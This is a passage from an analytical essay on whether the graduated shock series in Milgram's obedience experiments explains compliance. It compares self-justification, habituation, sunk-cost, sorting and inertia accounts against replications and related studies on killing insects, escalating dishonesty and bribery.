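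Burger realized how demanding the teacher's job was only when he and his colleagues practiced it for their replication. The routine had no breaks, because the experimenter had asked for a brisk pace and responded to any delay with a prod or an instruction. Burger points to research showing that people doing a distracting task are worse at judging the quality of an argument. Milgram likewise saw teachers concentrate on pronouncing the words beautifully and pressing the switches carefully.

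Inertia probably explains the early shocks better than the late ones, and Burger also thinks the lack of time mattered particularly in the early stages. Teachers who were arguing with the experimenter had obviously thought about stopping, so something other than inertia must have kept them going, and fear of a confrontation is a better candidate.

Burger guesses that significantly fewer teachers would have continued if the experimenter had given them a few minutes to think after the learner's first protest. Self-justification doesn't clearly predict either outcome, because a teacher could use the time to realize that he was doing wrong or to think of better excuses. Gibson found that in three of Milgram's sessions, the experimenter responded to a teacher who tried to stop by leaving the room, apparently to speak to the learner. These pauses can't test Burger's guess, because there were too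 few of them and the visit itself may have reassured the teacher.

### Believing in the science

Some explanations depend very little on the gradual increase in shocks. The best known is *engaged followership*, which Birney, Reicher and colleagues apply to people's willingness to follow harmful instructions in *Engaged followership and toxic science*. According to this account, teachers continue because they identify with the scientific project and with the experimenter as its representative. Such a person might give a strong shock without working up to it. When Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, asked people why they had obeyed orders to shock someone, they mentioned helping the research 31 out of 70 times. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, found that nine of ten people stopped at once when the experimenter told them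 they had no choice, so orders alone did not keep them going. However, the experimenter gave that order only to people who had already resisted the milder prods, and they may have been about to quit anyway. Grzyb and Dolinski object that people obeyed just as much in a recent experiment that presented the task as a commercial marketing test. They also think that people may say they were helping science to protect their self-esteem. If they are wrong and most teachers would have given severe shocks for the sake of research alone, the gradual series can explain only the behavior of the rest.

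### What each account predicts

An experimenter could try to tell these accounts apart by changing one part of the procedure at a time. The table shows how each change should affect the number of people who refuse. These predictions are based on reasoning, not experimental results.

| Account | New teacher takes over halfway | New experimenter takes over halfway | Series starts at 300 volts | Pause for reflection |
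|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | More refuse, since the new teacher has nothing to defend | Little change | More refuse | Unclear |
| Contrast and habituation | Little change if he heard the earlier shocks; more refuse if he did not | Little change | More refuse | Somewhat more refuse, as alarm returns |
| Sunk cost | Little change, since stopping would still waste the lesson | Little change | More refuse | Little change |
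| Obligation to the experimenter | Little change if he has made the same promise | More refuse, since the teacher owes the new man less | Little change, unless 300 volts exceeds what he thought he had agreed to | Little change if he must still refuse face to face |
| Inertia | More refuse at the handover | Somewhat more refuse, because of the interruption | More refuse | More refuse |

In one condition of Burger's 2009 replication, participants watched another supposed volunteer give the first shocks and refuse to go beyond 90 volts. The experimenter then told the participants to take over as teacher. When the learner demanded to be let out at 150 volts, participants had given only a handful of shocks themselves and had just seen someone refuse, which should have made it easier to stop.

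Even so, 63 percent were willing to continue past 150 volts, compared with the 70 percent that The Psychologist reports for Burger's main group. The difference was not statistically significant. The similar rates count somewhat against self-justification and fit the idea that people can get used to the shocks just by listening to the earlier ones. But with 30 people in one group and 40 in the other, Burger could easily have missed a drop of 20 percentage points. Miller, in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)*, cautions that the result has no clear explanation.

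Researchers have tested the sunk-cost predictions mainly with investments. The Acme questionnaire suggests that a newcomer would still want to finish what others had started, but Staw's experiment suggests that he would be less committed to it. Students answering a questionnaire have time to reflect, so a pause might do little to reduce the sunk-cost effect.

Milgram never changed the experimenter partway through a session, although this would be the best way to isolate the effect of obligation. In 2016, Doliński and Grzyb tested the effect of starting high by comparing a single serious shock with a gradual series.

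## Tests of the gradual series in obedience experiments

Every teacher in Milgram's laboratory sat in front of the same 30 switches, so comparing his conditions can't show how much the gradual series contributed. Haslam and colleagues make this gap easy to check, because they tried to describe the conditions fully enough to tell each one from the rest. They settled on 14 properties:

- **The learner:** whether he mentioned heart trouble at the outset, and whether he reserved the right to leave
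- **The teacher:** sex, and whether fellow teachers pressed him to obey or to disobey
- **The experimenter:** whether there were two of them, whether a supposed volunteer took over the role, whether he left the shock level open, and whether the orders conflicted
- **Teacher and learner:** how near they sat, whether they knew each other, and whether someone else pressed the switch
- **Teacher and experimenter:** whether the experimenter left the room
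- **The setting:** Yale or the shabby office

None of the 14 properties in the analysis concerns the number of switches, the size of the steps or the strength of the first shock. The properties distinguish all but two pairs of the 21 conditions, so the omission is not an oversight. One pair differed only in the actors, and the other only in how an absent experimenter left his instructions.

The share of teachers who finished ranged from 1 in 40 to 37 in 40 across experiments with the same shock panel, so the gradual series was not enough to produce obedience. Because the series never changed, it can't explain why the results differed, but it may still have been necessary for obedience.

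A few of the less familiar conditions bear on self-justification all the same.

| Condition | Teachers who reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another supposed volunteer presses the switch, and the teacher only reads the words | 37 of 40 |
| Learner mentions heart trouble | 26 of 40 |
| The same, with different actors as learner and experimenter | 20 of 40 |
| Learner agrees to take part only if he can leave when he wants | 16 of 40 |
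| Two fellow teachers propose ever higher shocks, but the participant can hold the level down | 7 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative of the teacher | 3 of 20 |
| Teacher chooses every shock level alone | 1 of 40 |

Almost all the teachers who only read the words continued, though they had done less harm and so had less to justify. Of the 20 teachers who shocked a friend, 17 stopped, though they had more to justify than usual. If people continued mainly because they needed to defend their past shocks, one would expect roughly the opposite. The test isn't clean, because teachers also had less reason to stop when they only read words and more reason when they were hurting a friend. Still, any extra need for justification among those who shocked a friend was plainly weaker than their reasons for quitting.

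Results from groups this small can be unreliable. The two heart-trouble conditions used the same procedure with different actors, yet their obedience rates differ by 15 percentage points. Obedience in the condition where the learner reserved the right to leave looks much lower when compared with the heart-trouble group in which 26 participants obeyed than with the one in which 20 did. When Haslam and colleagues analyzed all the conditions together, the learner's proviso had no statistically reliable effect.

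### When nobody orders the increase

If teachers justify each shock by giving the next, as Milgram thought, they should raise the shock level without being told to. In one condition, teachers chose the level themselves. This removed the order to go higher but kept everything else Milgram's explanation requires: a teacher, a panel and a growing number of shocks he had already given. Almost all of these teachers kept to low shock levels.

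Teachers who chose their own shock levels had also hurt someone, and had done so more freely than teachers in the standard procedure. According to older versions of dissonance theory, they should have had more to justify. But a teacher who has given 60 volts can justify that shock by giving 60 volts again, which works as well as giving a stronger shock and doesn't create anything worse to justify. Self-justification can therefore explain, at most, why a person continues, but not why the shocks get stronger. In the standard procedure, they got stronger because teachers were told to move to a higher switch after every mistake.

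Pressure from other people could not fully replace that rule. In the group-choice condition, two actors posing as fellow teachers always proposed a higher shock before the participant chose. The lowest of the three proposals set the shock, so the participant could hold the level down without leaving or arguing with the experimenter. Seven of 40 participants let it rise to 450 volts, compared with one of 40 when participants acted alone, although a difference of six people could just about be due to chance.

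Haslam and colleagues found that not directing teachers to raise the shock level had a larger effect than any other property they coded. In the three conditions without this direction, 12 percent of the 100 teachers reached the highest level, compared with 49 percent in the other conditions. After controlling for the other coded properties, the odds of reaching the highest level were about one-sixteenth as high without the direction.

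An order to go higher and a finely graded panel may each work only in combination with the other, so it would be a mistake to conclude that small steps did nothing. Testing this requires keeping the order and removing the small steps.

### One strong shock instead of ten rising ones

Gilbert wondered what people would do if the experimenter began by telling them to give a severe shock of, say, 150 volts. *One serious shock versus gradated series of shocks* (Doliński and Grzyb, 2016) compared this procedure with the gradual series. It is the most direct test of the gradual series in an obedience experiment, and it did not establish Gilbert's account. Grzyb and Doliński cited this study in 2017 when they wrote that the multiple foot-in-the-door reading "has not been demonstrated empirically yet". They would very probably not have written this if people ordered straight to a strong shock had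 refused in large numbers.

They still use the idea in the same article to explain how ordinary Germans might have moved from painting a Star of David on a shop window to throwing a stone through it, and then to much worse acts. NCN's *Avoidance*, the public summary of a later grant from Poland's National Science Centre with Doliński as principal investigator, still lists the role of the foot-in-the-door technique in obedience as a question to investigate. They also returned to the idea in their 2020 book on obedience. Failing to demonstrate an effect does not prove that there is none, and how strongly it counts against the effect depends on what the experiment could have detected.

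#### The 150-volt limit

Polish obedience experiments of this period follow a procedure that Burger devised in the United States to study obedience without putting anyone through Milgram's full session. Burger repeated Milgram's heart-trouble condition only up to the 150-volt switch, because most people who went past that switch in Milgram's laboratory had continued to the last one.

He also screened out anyone who seemed likely to react badly, reduced the sample shock from 45 volts to 15, and told participants repeatedly that they could leave and keep the money. A clinical psychologist played the experimenter and was told to end the session at any sign of excessive stress. Even with these safeguards, the share of people willing to go on after the learner's demand was not significantly lower than in Milgram's version.

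Stopping at 150 volts is a sensible way to protect participants, but it excludes two thirds of the shock levels. A teacher who has given ten shocks has far fewer to justify than one who has given 25, so any effect of accumulated shocks should be weakest in this early range. If a study that stops at 150 volts finds no effect of the gradual series, the series might still matter at 300.

Some of the Polish versions differ from Milgram's in further ways that matter for Gilbert's argument. Milgram's experimenter stated the rule once and then only told people to continue. In the 2017 and 2025 experiments, the participant had to wait after every mistake until the experimenter told him to give the shock, so each step came with its own order. The learner grunted at the first switch, so the series had little of a harmless start. For the 2025 experiment, Grzyb and Dolinski also spared the participants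 the learner's demand for release, which removed the one clear breakpoint on this part of the panel.

#### How large a difference a study could find

Nearly everyone obeys in these experiments. In the standard conditions, 17 of 20 people reached 150 volts in 2017, and 36 of 40 did in 2025. Figures like these make it easy to calculate how many people would have to refuse a single strong shock for the difference from the standard condition to be statistically significant.

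| People in each group | Obey after a gradual series | Refusals needed among those told to give 150 volts at once |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 10 |
| 40 | 36 | 12 |

With 40 people in each group, refusals would have to triple from 4 to 12 for the difference to be statistically significant. The average foot-in-the-door effect is about 17 percentage points when half of all people agree. A researcher would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of that size, from 90 percent obedience to 73 percent. A study with groups of 20 or 40 could therefore rule out the idea that hardly anyone would give a strong shock without working up to it, but it could easily miss an average-sized effect of gradual escalation.

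High obedience has made other differences hard to detect. When Doliński and colleagues ran the procedure in Poland in 2015, participants were three times as likely to quit when the learner was a woman, but only 10 percent of participants quit, so even a threefold difference was not significant. High obedience leaves little room for a change to the procedure to increase it, but plenty of room for a decrease, which is what Gilbert's account predicts for a sudden strong shock.

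#### Ten chances to refuse

The two groups also differ in how many chances they have to refuse. Someone told to give 150 volts at once has one chance, while someone who works up to it has ten. In Grzyb and Doliński's 2017 experiment, which compared the standard procedure with one in which the teacher expected to become the learner, 5 of 40 people refused: one at the 60-volt switch, one at 105 volts and three at 120. All 35 who reached the 150-volt switch pressed it.

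Suppose that 35 of another 40 people had pressed that switch when the experimenter asked for it immediately. The gradual series would then have produced no extra obedience overall, since 35 people gave the shock either way. Counting only the people who reached the last switch gradually would make the series seem to increase compliance, because it would leave out the five people most ready to refuse, who had already left. All of those who remained pressed the switch, compared with 87.5 percent of the people asked immediately.

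The overall figure is the right one for a practical question, such as whether someone who wants people to give a strong shock should build up to it. It is less useful for testing whether each shock changes the person who gives it. If ten small steps make people more likely to continue but also give them ten chances to stop, the two effects could cancel out, and a study would find no overall effect even though both were real.

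These five refusals also count a little against the claim that people need a breakpoint to stop. One person stopped at the 105-volt switch, even though the learner's cries were growing at a steady rate and nothing set that switch apart from the ones next to it.

### Refusal rates in the 1963 experiment

Milgram (1963) recorded the last shock that each of the 40 men in his experiment gave. Dividing the number of men who quit at each switch by the number still taking part gives the quitting rate at that switch. These rates show whether the men became less likely to stop as they gave more shocks.

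The learner first pounded on the wall at 300 volts, and 5 of the 40 men refused to give the next shock. Four of the remaining 35 refused the one after that, followed by 2 of the remaining 31. The refusal rate then fell further, and none of the last 26 men refused any shock.

The fall in the refusal rate is very unlikely to be due to chance. Over the six switches from 315 to 390 volts, the men refused 7.4 percent of the time. If that rate had held at each later switch, the probability that all 26 remaining men would press the last four switches would have been about 1 in 3,000.

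This pattern would appear even if giving shocks had no effect on the men and they had simply differed from the start. It is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the gradual steps make it harder to stop. Two small models illustrate this.

In the *entrapment model*, all 40 men are alike. Each has a 13 percent chance of refusing the first shock after the pounding, and every further shock he gives cuts that chance by 30 percent. At the *k*th switch after the pounding, his chance of refusing is

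0.13 × 0.7<sup>*k* − 1</sup>

In the *sorting model*, nobody changes. Twenty-six men would never refuse, and the other 14 have a 40 percent chance of refusing at every switch, however many shocks they have given. The expected number of refusals at the *k*th switch is

14 × 0.4 × 0.6<sup>*k* − 1</sup>

| Shock ordered | Men still taking part | Men who refused | Refusal rate | Refusals in the entrapment model | Refusals in the sorting model |
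|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315 volts | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| 330 volts | 35 | 4 | 11.4% | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 345 volts | 31 | 2 | 6.5% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 360 volts | 29 | 1 | 3.4% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 375 volts | 28 | 1 | 3.6% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 390 volts | 27 | 1 | 3.7% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 405 to 450 volts (four switches) | 26 | 0 | 0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Both models' predictions are within about one man of the real figure in every row. In the sorting model, the refusal rate among those still present falls from 14 percent to less than 2 percent by the sixth switch, even though no individual becomes more obedient. The people inclined to refuse leave first, so people who would never refuse make up a growing share of those who remain.

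With 14 refusals, no statistical test could choose between the models, and other values would fit about as well. Both models may also be partly right. Another explanation, which needs neither model, is that the learner stopped giving people reasons to quit. He pounded for the last time at 315 volts and then fell silent. Nothing new happened after that, so if people quit at breakpoints, refusals should dwindle.

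The early part of the session is more promising for telling these explanations apart. All 40 men gave the first 20 shocks, so sorting can't have affected who was at the generator when the pounding began. Milgram had every teacher give the same number of shocks before the learner protested, but an experimenter could have some give 5 mild shocks and others 20. If nobody quit before the protest, the two groups would contain the same kinds of people, and any difference in refusals would have to come from what they had already done.

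Virtual reality might allow such a test without the 150-volt limit. In 2006, Slater and colleagues ran a version of Milgram's experiment in which participants shocked a computer-generated learner. Those who could see and hear her were more affected and less compliant than those who communicated with her only by text. However, participants who know the learner isn't real have much less to justify.

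### The demand to be let out

Two versions of Milgram's experiment can be compared at the 150-volt switch, although he didn't plan the comparison. In the 1963 version the learner was silent at this switch, and all 40 teachers carried on. In the heart-trouble version he demanded to be let out, and 7 of 40 had stopped by then. The panel, the label and the size of the step were the same in both. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in 85 comparisons, but the two groups had also heard different things before reaching the switch.

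Packer found that refusals clustered at 150 volts in all eight of the experiments he combined. The voltage can't be the reason. People stop when the learner withdraws his consent, and they rarely stop afterwards. In the heart-trouble condition, 33 teachers went past 150 volts and 26 finished. The other 7 dropped out over the remaining 20 switches, a refusal rate of about 1.2 percent per switch. During those 20 switches, the learner screamed, mentioned his heart again, refused to answer and fell silent.

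This low rate fits both Packer's view that the decision at 150 volts commits the teacher and the view that the most reluctant teachers had already left. A teacher who has decided that the learner's wish to leave doesn't count may not find his later screams any more persuasive, because they express more pain but don't raise a new question of principle.

In Packer's comparison, only the refusals at 150 volts rose and fell with an experiment's overall disobedience, which slightly favors the idea that the decision itself matters. If moving the learner closer or weakening the experimenter's authority had made every shock harder to give, the extra refusals should have been spread across all the voltage levels. These changes seem to have mattered mainly at 150 volts, when the teacher had to choose whose wishes to respect. But the comparison doesn't show whether making that choice then changed people.

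### Early objections

If every shock adds to the pressure to continue, teachers who object early should find it easier to stop. Someone who first objects at the fifth switch has much less to justify than someone who waits until the twentieth.

In 1995, Andre Modigliani and François Rochat analyzed recordings of Milgram's sessions in the shabby office and found that the earlier a teacher began to resist the experimenter, the more likely he was to defy him eventually. Entrapment predicts this, but so does sorting, since a person strongly disposed to refuse will probably object sooner and leave more often. To separate the two, something other than the teacher's character would have to determine when he first objected. For instance, the learner could complain early to some teachers and late to others, chosen at random.

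According to Grzyb and Dolinski, teachers who had needed prods were the ones who most often quit later, which fits entrapment less well. Many teachers objected, heard a prod and gave the next shock anyway. Having just done something they had said they didn't want to do, they should have had a particularly strong need for justification. If continuing satisfied that need, they should have settled down.

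Burger and his colleagues found a different pattern when they counted remarks that showed concern for the learner, according to Jarrett (2011) in *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies*. Participants who made more of these remarks needed more prods but were just as likely to give the 150-volt shock. The short procedure may explain the discrepancy. It ended when the learner first asked to leave, so some of the worried participants might have quit a few switches later. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) make the same point about their own experiment.

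Jarrett reports that the prods worked less well as they came to resemble orders, and nobody in Burger's replication obeyed the fourth. Grzyb and Dolinski's explanation is that the experimenter had promised participants they could withdraw at any time, then told them they had no choice. That contradiction may have acted as a breakpoint. Until then the experimenter had only asked for more of what they had agreed to, but now he was breaking his side of the agreement, and participants could refuse for that reason without condemning the shocks they had already given.

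### What the teachers said afterwards

None of this evidence shows whether the teachers had the motive that distinguishes self-justification from rival explanations. Knowing what they were thinking would help answer that question.

In the interviews that Hollander and Turowetz analyzed, teachers explained their behavior in widely varying ways, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that gives everyone the same reason. A common answer was that the learner was not really being harmed, but this is almost impossible to use as evidence about self-justification. A teacher who believed it from the start, and so had nothing to justify, would sound the same on tape as one who talked himself into it at 200 volts, as the theory describes.

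Even people who had this motive would be unlikely to name it, because saying "I gave the next shock so that I wouldn't have to admit the last one was wrong" would be that admission. The absence of such remarks is therefore weak evidence against the motive.

Milgram also asked participants to divide 100 percent of the responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. According to Grzyb and Dolinski's summary, those who had defied the experimenter held themselves mainly responsible, while those who had obeyed to the end blamed the experimenter only slightly more than themselves. Obedient participants thus still held themselves partly responsible, which leaves room for self-justification. But they answered after the session, and Grzyb and Dolinski point out that their view may have been quite different while the experimenter was prodding them.

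### Whether they thought the shocks were real

Gina Perry and colleagues re-examined an unpublished analysis by Taketo Murata, Milgram's research assistant, who had compared the level of shock participants gave with how firmly they said they had believed the shocks were real. In 18 of 23 conditions, participants who fully believed they were hurting the learner gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts.

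If that is right, it would explain how the sorting model works. People who thought the screams were real would have left, so skeptics would have made up a growing share of those who continued up the shock panel. These skeptics had guessed that the screams were fake, so they had no victim to worry about and no earlier cruelty to excuse. The low refusal rates after 150 volts would then be much weaker evidence of how ordinary people behave when they believe they are torturing someone.

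However, participants gave these answers after the experiment, when those who had gone to 450 volts had a strong motive to remember doubting that the shocks were real. Self-justification would produce the same association between doubt and obedience, but with obedience leading to the reported doubt. Haslam and colleagues list doubts of this kind as a limitation of their own synthesis, and add that Milgram's notes describe some conditions as hard for participants to take seriously. Widespread disbelief is also hard to reconcile with the trembling and seizures that Milgram's observers recorded. Many teachers were probably unsure, and an unsure person can lean toward whichever belief makes the next switch easier to press.

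### How the lesson fell apart

Kaposi and Sumeghy's study of how and when teachers broke the rules of the lesson provides the most detailed evidence on what happened between one shock and the next.

According to Petrova, teachers committed few violations while the learner was quiet. Violations rose sharply once his protests grew intense and, among the teachers who finished, stayed high after he fell silent. If the screaming had merely flustered the teachers, they would probably have recovered when it stopped. In *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, an essay on the study, Robbins notes that more than 60 percent of the obedient teachers were still skipping steps in every remaining sequence up to 450 volts.

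Teachers also gradually skipped parts of the lesson, a second progression that nobody had designed. The experimenter rarely corrected them, so they may have learned from each uncorrected lapse that only the shocks mattered. Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that his silence worked as a form of coercion, because the stated rules no longer applied but people still had to give the shocks. A teacher who would never have agreed to shock a man without a lesson could end up doing so by skipping one step at a time. Gilbert makes a similar argument about the rising voltage, but here the task gradually lost its purpose.

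The comparison between obedient teachers and those who quit is weakened because the obedient teachers spent longer in the stressful part of the session. Robbins partly addresses this by reporting how often teachers talked over the learner in sequences where he was protesting. Obedient teachers did so 28.7 percent of the time, compared with 9.4 percent for those who later quit, and their rate was higher in every such sequence. The groups therefore already differed while they were hearing the same protests and giving the same shocks. Seven of the teachers who quit had not broken any rules before they refused.

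A difference that appears this early suggests that the teachers already differed, more than that the gradual series entrapped some of them. Teachers who waited for the learner to finish speaking were still treating him as a participant in a lesson, and they could notice when he stopped being one. But talking over the learner as he asked to be let out may also have made it harder to listen to him the next time.

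Obedient teachers also failed to announce the voltage more often. Milgram had wanted teachers to announce it to remind them that the shocks were getting stronger. Robbins thinks that those who dropped the announcement had stopped telling themselves what they were doing. This is a way of avoiding guilt, but it differs from the justification that Milgram described. A person who justifies his last shock by giving a stronger one has to compare the two, whereas someone who stops reading out the voltage avoids thinking about how strong the shocks are.

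## Whether small wrongs lead to larger ones

Milgram's teachers raised the voltage because the experimenter told them to, so it is hard to know how giving the earlier shocks affected them. Other researchers have run experiments without the order to escalate, in which people decide for themselves how much to punish, kill or cheat. These researchers test whether one bad act makes people more likely to commit more or worse ones. If people escalate because they justify what they have already done, they should escalate in these experiments too, perhaps more strongly, because they have nobody else to blame.

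### Choosing the punishment

Jeffrey Goldstein, Roger Davis and Dennis Herman reported in 1975 that people escalate without orders. Their participants chose how strongly to respond to a learner's answers, and chose stronger responses as the trials went on. Reluctant participants could pick a low level instead of leaving, so the rise probably didn't come from them dropping out, as it might have in Milgram's data.

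The rise could have had other causes, though. Teachers may think a learner who keeps making mistakes needs firmer treatment, and they may just want to try the other buttons. The rise may also have limits. When Milgram let teachers choose the shock level, almost all kept it low.

Goldstein, Davis and colleagues (1981), in *Retarding the escalation of aggression*, looked for ways to stop the escalation. In the first of three experiments, they interrupted some participants halfway through and had some of those review their responses so far. Neither the interruption nor the review made any difference. This counts against both Gilbert's account and inertia, because an interruption is a fairly obvious breakpoint and reviewing one's responses should make it harder to continue without thinking.

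In the second experiment, half the participants expected to meet the learner afterwards, and this didn't slow their escalation either. Expecting a meeting had reduced contempt for the victim in Davis and Jones's experiment, so if contempt were driving the escalation, the same expectation should have slowed it. In the third experiment, some participants had a "hot-line" for summoning the experimenter, and they used milder levels overall. The line resembles Ross and Nisbett's panic button, although a lower overall level doesn't mean that participants stopped escalating.

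Some participants in these experiments rewarded correct answers instead of punishing wrong ones. Goldstein and colleagues describe the escalation as a rise in the intensity of "reinforcement", which covers both rewards and punishments. If people also increase rewards over time, guilt can't be the general explanation for escalation, because people don't need to justify being generous.

### Killing insects

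Andy Martens, a psychologist at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, used pill bugs (woodlice) to test whether killing leads to more killing. His team turned a coffee grinder into an "extermination machine" with a tube for dropping in the bugs. Improbable Research's *Dr. Martens’ Extermination Machine* (2012) explains that a hidden stopper kept the bugs away from the blades and torn paper in the grinder made a convincing noise.

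In the first experiments, published in 2007, the researchers had participants put either few or many bugs into the machine as practice, then let them continue at their own pace. Those who had started with more went on to kill more, but only if they saw themselves as somewhat similar to bugs. The researchers expected this, because killing something a little like oneself should be harder to live with. In a third experiment, among people who had killed more at the start, those who then killed more felt better afterwards. These results are among the few that fit Milgram's idea that a further act relieves discomfort about the last one.

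The practice round might just have made people quicker, so the team repeated the experiment with a control group who knew that no bugs would die (abstract reprinted in Lewis, 2010, *Crossing the Line*). Participants began with either one bug or five. Starting with five led people to put in more bugs afterwards only if they believed they were killing them. Among those who started with five, the believers also went on to put in more bugs than the control group.

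A researcher who tells someone to kill five bugs may give the impression that killing a lot of them is fine, so Martens and Kosloff (2012), in *Evidence that Killing Escalates Within‐Subjects in a Bug‐Killing Paradigm*, gave everyone the same instructions. According to Jarrett (2012), in *How killing begets more killing (of bugs)*, each of 50 students had 12 seconds alone with 21 woodlice and could put in as many as they liked. The researcher then came back and told them to do it again.

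| Average number of bugs put in | First 12 seconds | Second 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the killing was real | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Knew it was simulated | About 5.5 | About 5.5 |

Only the students who thought they were killing sped up, but they started slower than the others and ended at about the same speed, as one would expect if they were squeamish at first and got over it. Killing more in the second round to justify the first could produce the same figures, but the figures can be explained without it. The 2010 result is better evidence for such a motive, because fading squeamishness should at most bring people up to the level of the simulation, and those participants went beyond it.

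Martens led all three studies, so they are not independent of one another. They also measure how many bugs people kill, and killing a sixth woodlouse isn't obviously worse than killing a fifth. None of the studies tested whether the students would go on to kill a different kind of animal, such as a mouse.

### Approving somebody else's lies

The size of a wrong is easier to measure in research on dishonesty, because a lie can be worth more or less money. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, studied people who check other people's claims, as auditors do. They showed 76 participants pictures of a jar that held about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the true amount.

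For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, they rose by 40 cents a round until they reached the same level. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical estimates, the gradual group approved 52 percent of them and the abrupt group approved 24 percent.

Greed doesn't explain this very well. Approvers earned 4 percent of whatever they approved, or 56 cents for a $14 estimate, but a one-in-ten chance of a $5 penalty cost them 50 cents on average. In a second experiment, 74 participants switched after 12 rounds from approving estimates to making their own, and were paid only for accuracy. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the abrupt group $10.23, so the gradual group seemed to have lost track of how much was in the jar. If so, the experiment supports contrast more than self-justification, because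 a person who doesn't notice that a claim is false has nothing to justify.

A direct replication of one of the studies did not confirm the original results. Bazerman, who took part in the replication, reported this in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report where the data in their joint papers came from. He wrote that he no longer stands by the paper, that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and that he never had the raw data for any of them. The website was set up after allegations of data fabrication in some of Gino's other papers, which she has denied.

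### Cheating for more and more money

*The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) studied the people doing the cheating rather than observers. Participants had several rounds in which they could lie about their performance. In one group the payoff from cheating grew by steps, and in another it jumped to the top amount in the last round, so both groups ended with the same temptation. Big Think, citing an article by the researchers, reports that about half of the gradual group cheated in the first round and 60 percent in the last, compared with about 30 percent of the abrupt group.

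The difference in the last round is large, but the gradual group's own cheating grew by only about 10 percentage points, so nearly as many of its members cheated at the start as at the end. Half the participants would apparently lie for a trivial sum, while far fewer would begin by lying for a large one. This seems to fit Gilbert's idea of a harmless start better than the idea that each step makes it harder to stop.

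Reeck and Ariely (2025) report in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* that Welsh's team also measured excuses by asking participants, just before their last chance to cheat, how far they agreed with statements that made cheating seem acceptable. The gradual group agreed more, and participants who agreed more cheated more. This is closer to the test that Milgram never ran, asking teachers for their views partway up the panel. It still doesn't prove that the excuses caused the cheating, because the gradual group had also learned over several rounds that nobody checked, which could have encouraged both.

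The excuses were also easy to disrupt. The gradual increase had less effect when participants were asked to write about an outcome they wanted to avoid and how they would avoid it.

#### Lies that grow without a schedule

Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and colleagues published an experiment in 2016 in which the temptation to lie stayed constant. They had 80 volunteers look at jars of pennies and advise a partner on how much each contained. In some rounds, the volunteer would earn more if the partner guessed wrong. *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, a review of research on the amygdala, reports that the lies grew over the session when they benefited the volunteer. The researchers scanned 25 of the volunteers and found that the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, responded less and less to self-serving lies. A larger drop in this response in one round predicted a larger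 increase in dishonesty in the next.

This escalation happened without orders or a graded series of steps, whereas there was little escalation when Milgram let teachers choose the shock level. One reason for the difference may be that people earned more from bigger lies, while teachers gained nothing from stronger shocks. As their reaction fades, people can do more of what they already want to do, but Milgram's teachers mostly didn't want to give shocks.

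The brain data fit habituation better than self-justification. If lying produces less and less emotion, the liar has less discomfort to relieve through self-justification. But the amygdala responds to many things besides guilt, such as fear of getting caught, which would also fade as the lies went unpunished.

Reeck and Ariely asked whether people eventually stop being honest altogether. In their first experiment, 36 students saw 20 dots for a second and reported which side of a diagonal line had more. They earned 5 cents for answering "right" and half a cent for "left", whether or not they were correct. By the end of 100 trials, 19 of the students were giving the profitable answer every time. They switched to this anywhere between the 3rd trial and the 89th, and answered much faster afterwards. On trials where the honest answer was "left", their average time fell from 0.66 seconds to 0.39.

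The students had probably stopped looking at the dots. This is the kind of inertia Burger suspected in Milgram's teachers, and a student in that state isn't comparing his next lie with his last one. In a later experiment, making students' self-interested choices more noticeable hindered the switch, which recalls the obedient teachers who stopped announcing the voltage. Dan Ariely was an author of both studies of growing dishonesty, so they are not fully independent.

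Daniel Effron and colleagues found in 2015 that people cheat more when they know it is their last chance, apparently because they would regret missing it. Researchers who follow a single group over time could therefore mistake a rise in cheating near the end for a slippery slope. This last-chance effect can't explain the difference between the two groups in Welsh's experiment, because both had the same last round.

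### Going straight to the large bribe

Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017), in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, found the opposite of a slippery slope. In their first experiment, 86 students each played the head of a construction company bidding for contracts in an auction game. Some could first invite a public official to a banquet and later offer him a private vacation. The others could offer the vacation straight away, according to Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*. The banquet gave the player an advantage in a quarter of the later rounds, and the vacation gave one in all of them. Jewish Business News reports that both routes to the full advantage cost the same.

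More students gave the severe bribe when they could do so immediately. This result held in four experiments, and neither the payoffs nor the students' views of how wrong the acts were could explain it. The Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* describes the researchers' idea that people may find it easier to excuse one serious lapse than repeated corruption. On this view, people still protect their opinion of themselves, but they do so by limiting how many bad acts they commit.

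The result could also arise simply because students on the gradual route had to decide to bribe twice. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 percent of students would give the vacation if offered that choice immediately. On the gradual route, suppose 60 percent give the banquet and 80 percent of those go on to give the vacation. Only 48 percent of students would then give the vacation, even if giving the banquet had made them more willing to do so.

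This may be why Köbis and Welsh disagree. All of Welsh's participants could cheat in the last round, even if they had been honest until then, so earlier honesty removed nobody from the gradual group. The two teams also held different things constant, since small wrongs paid little in Welsh's experiment, while in Köbis's they led to an advantage that cost the same whether participants reached it gradually or all at once.

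### Making up for it

A bad act can also lead people to behave better to make up for it, an effect called *moral cleansing*. In the reverse effect, *moral licensing*, people who have done good feel free to behave worse.

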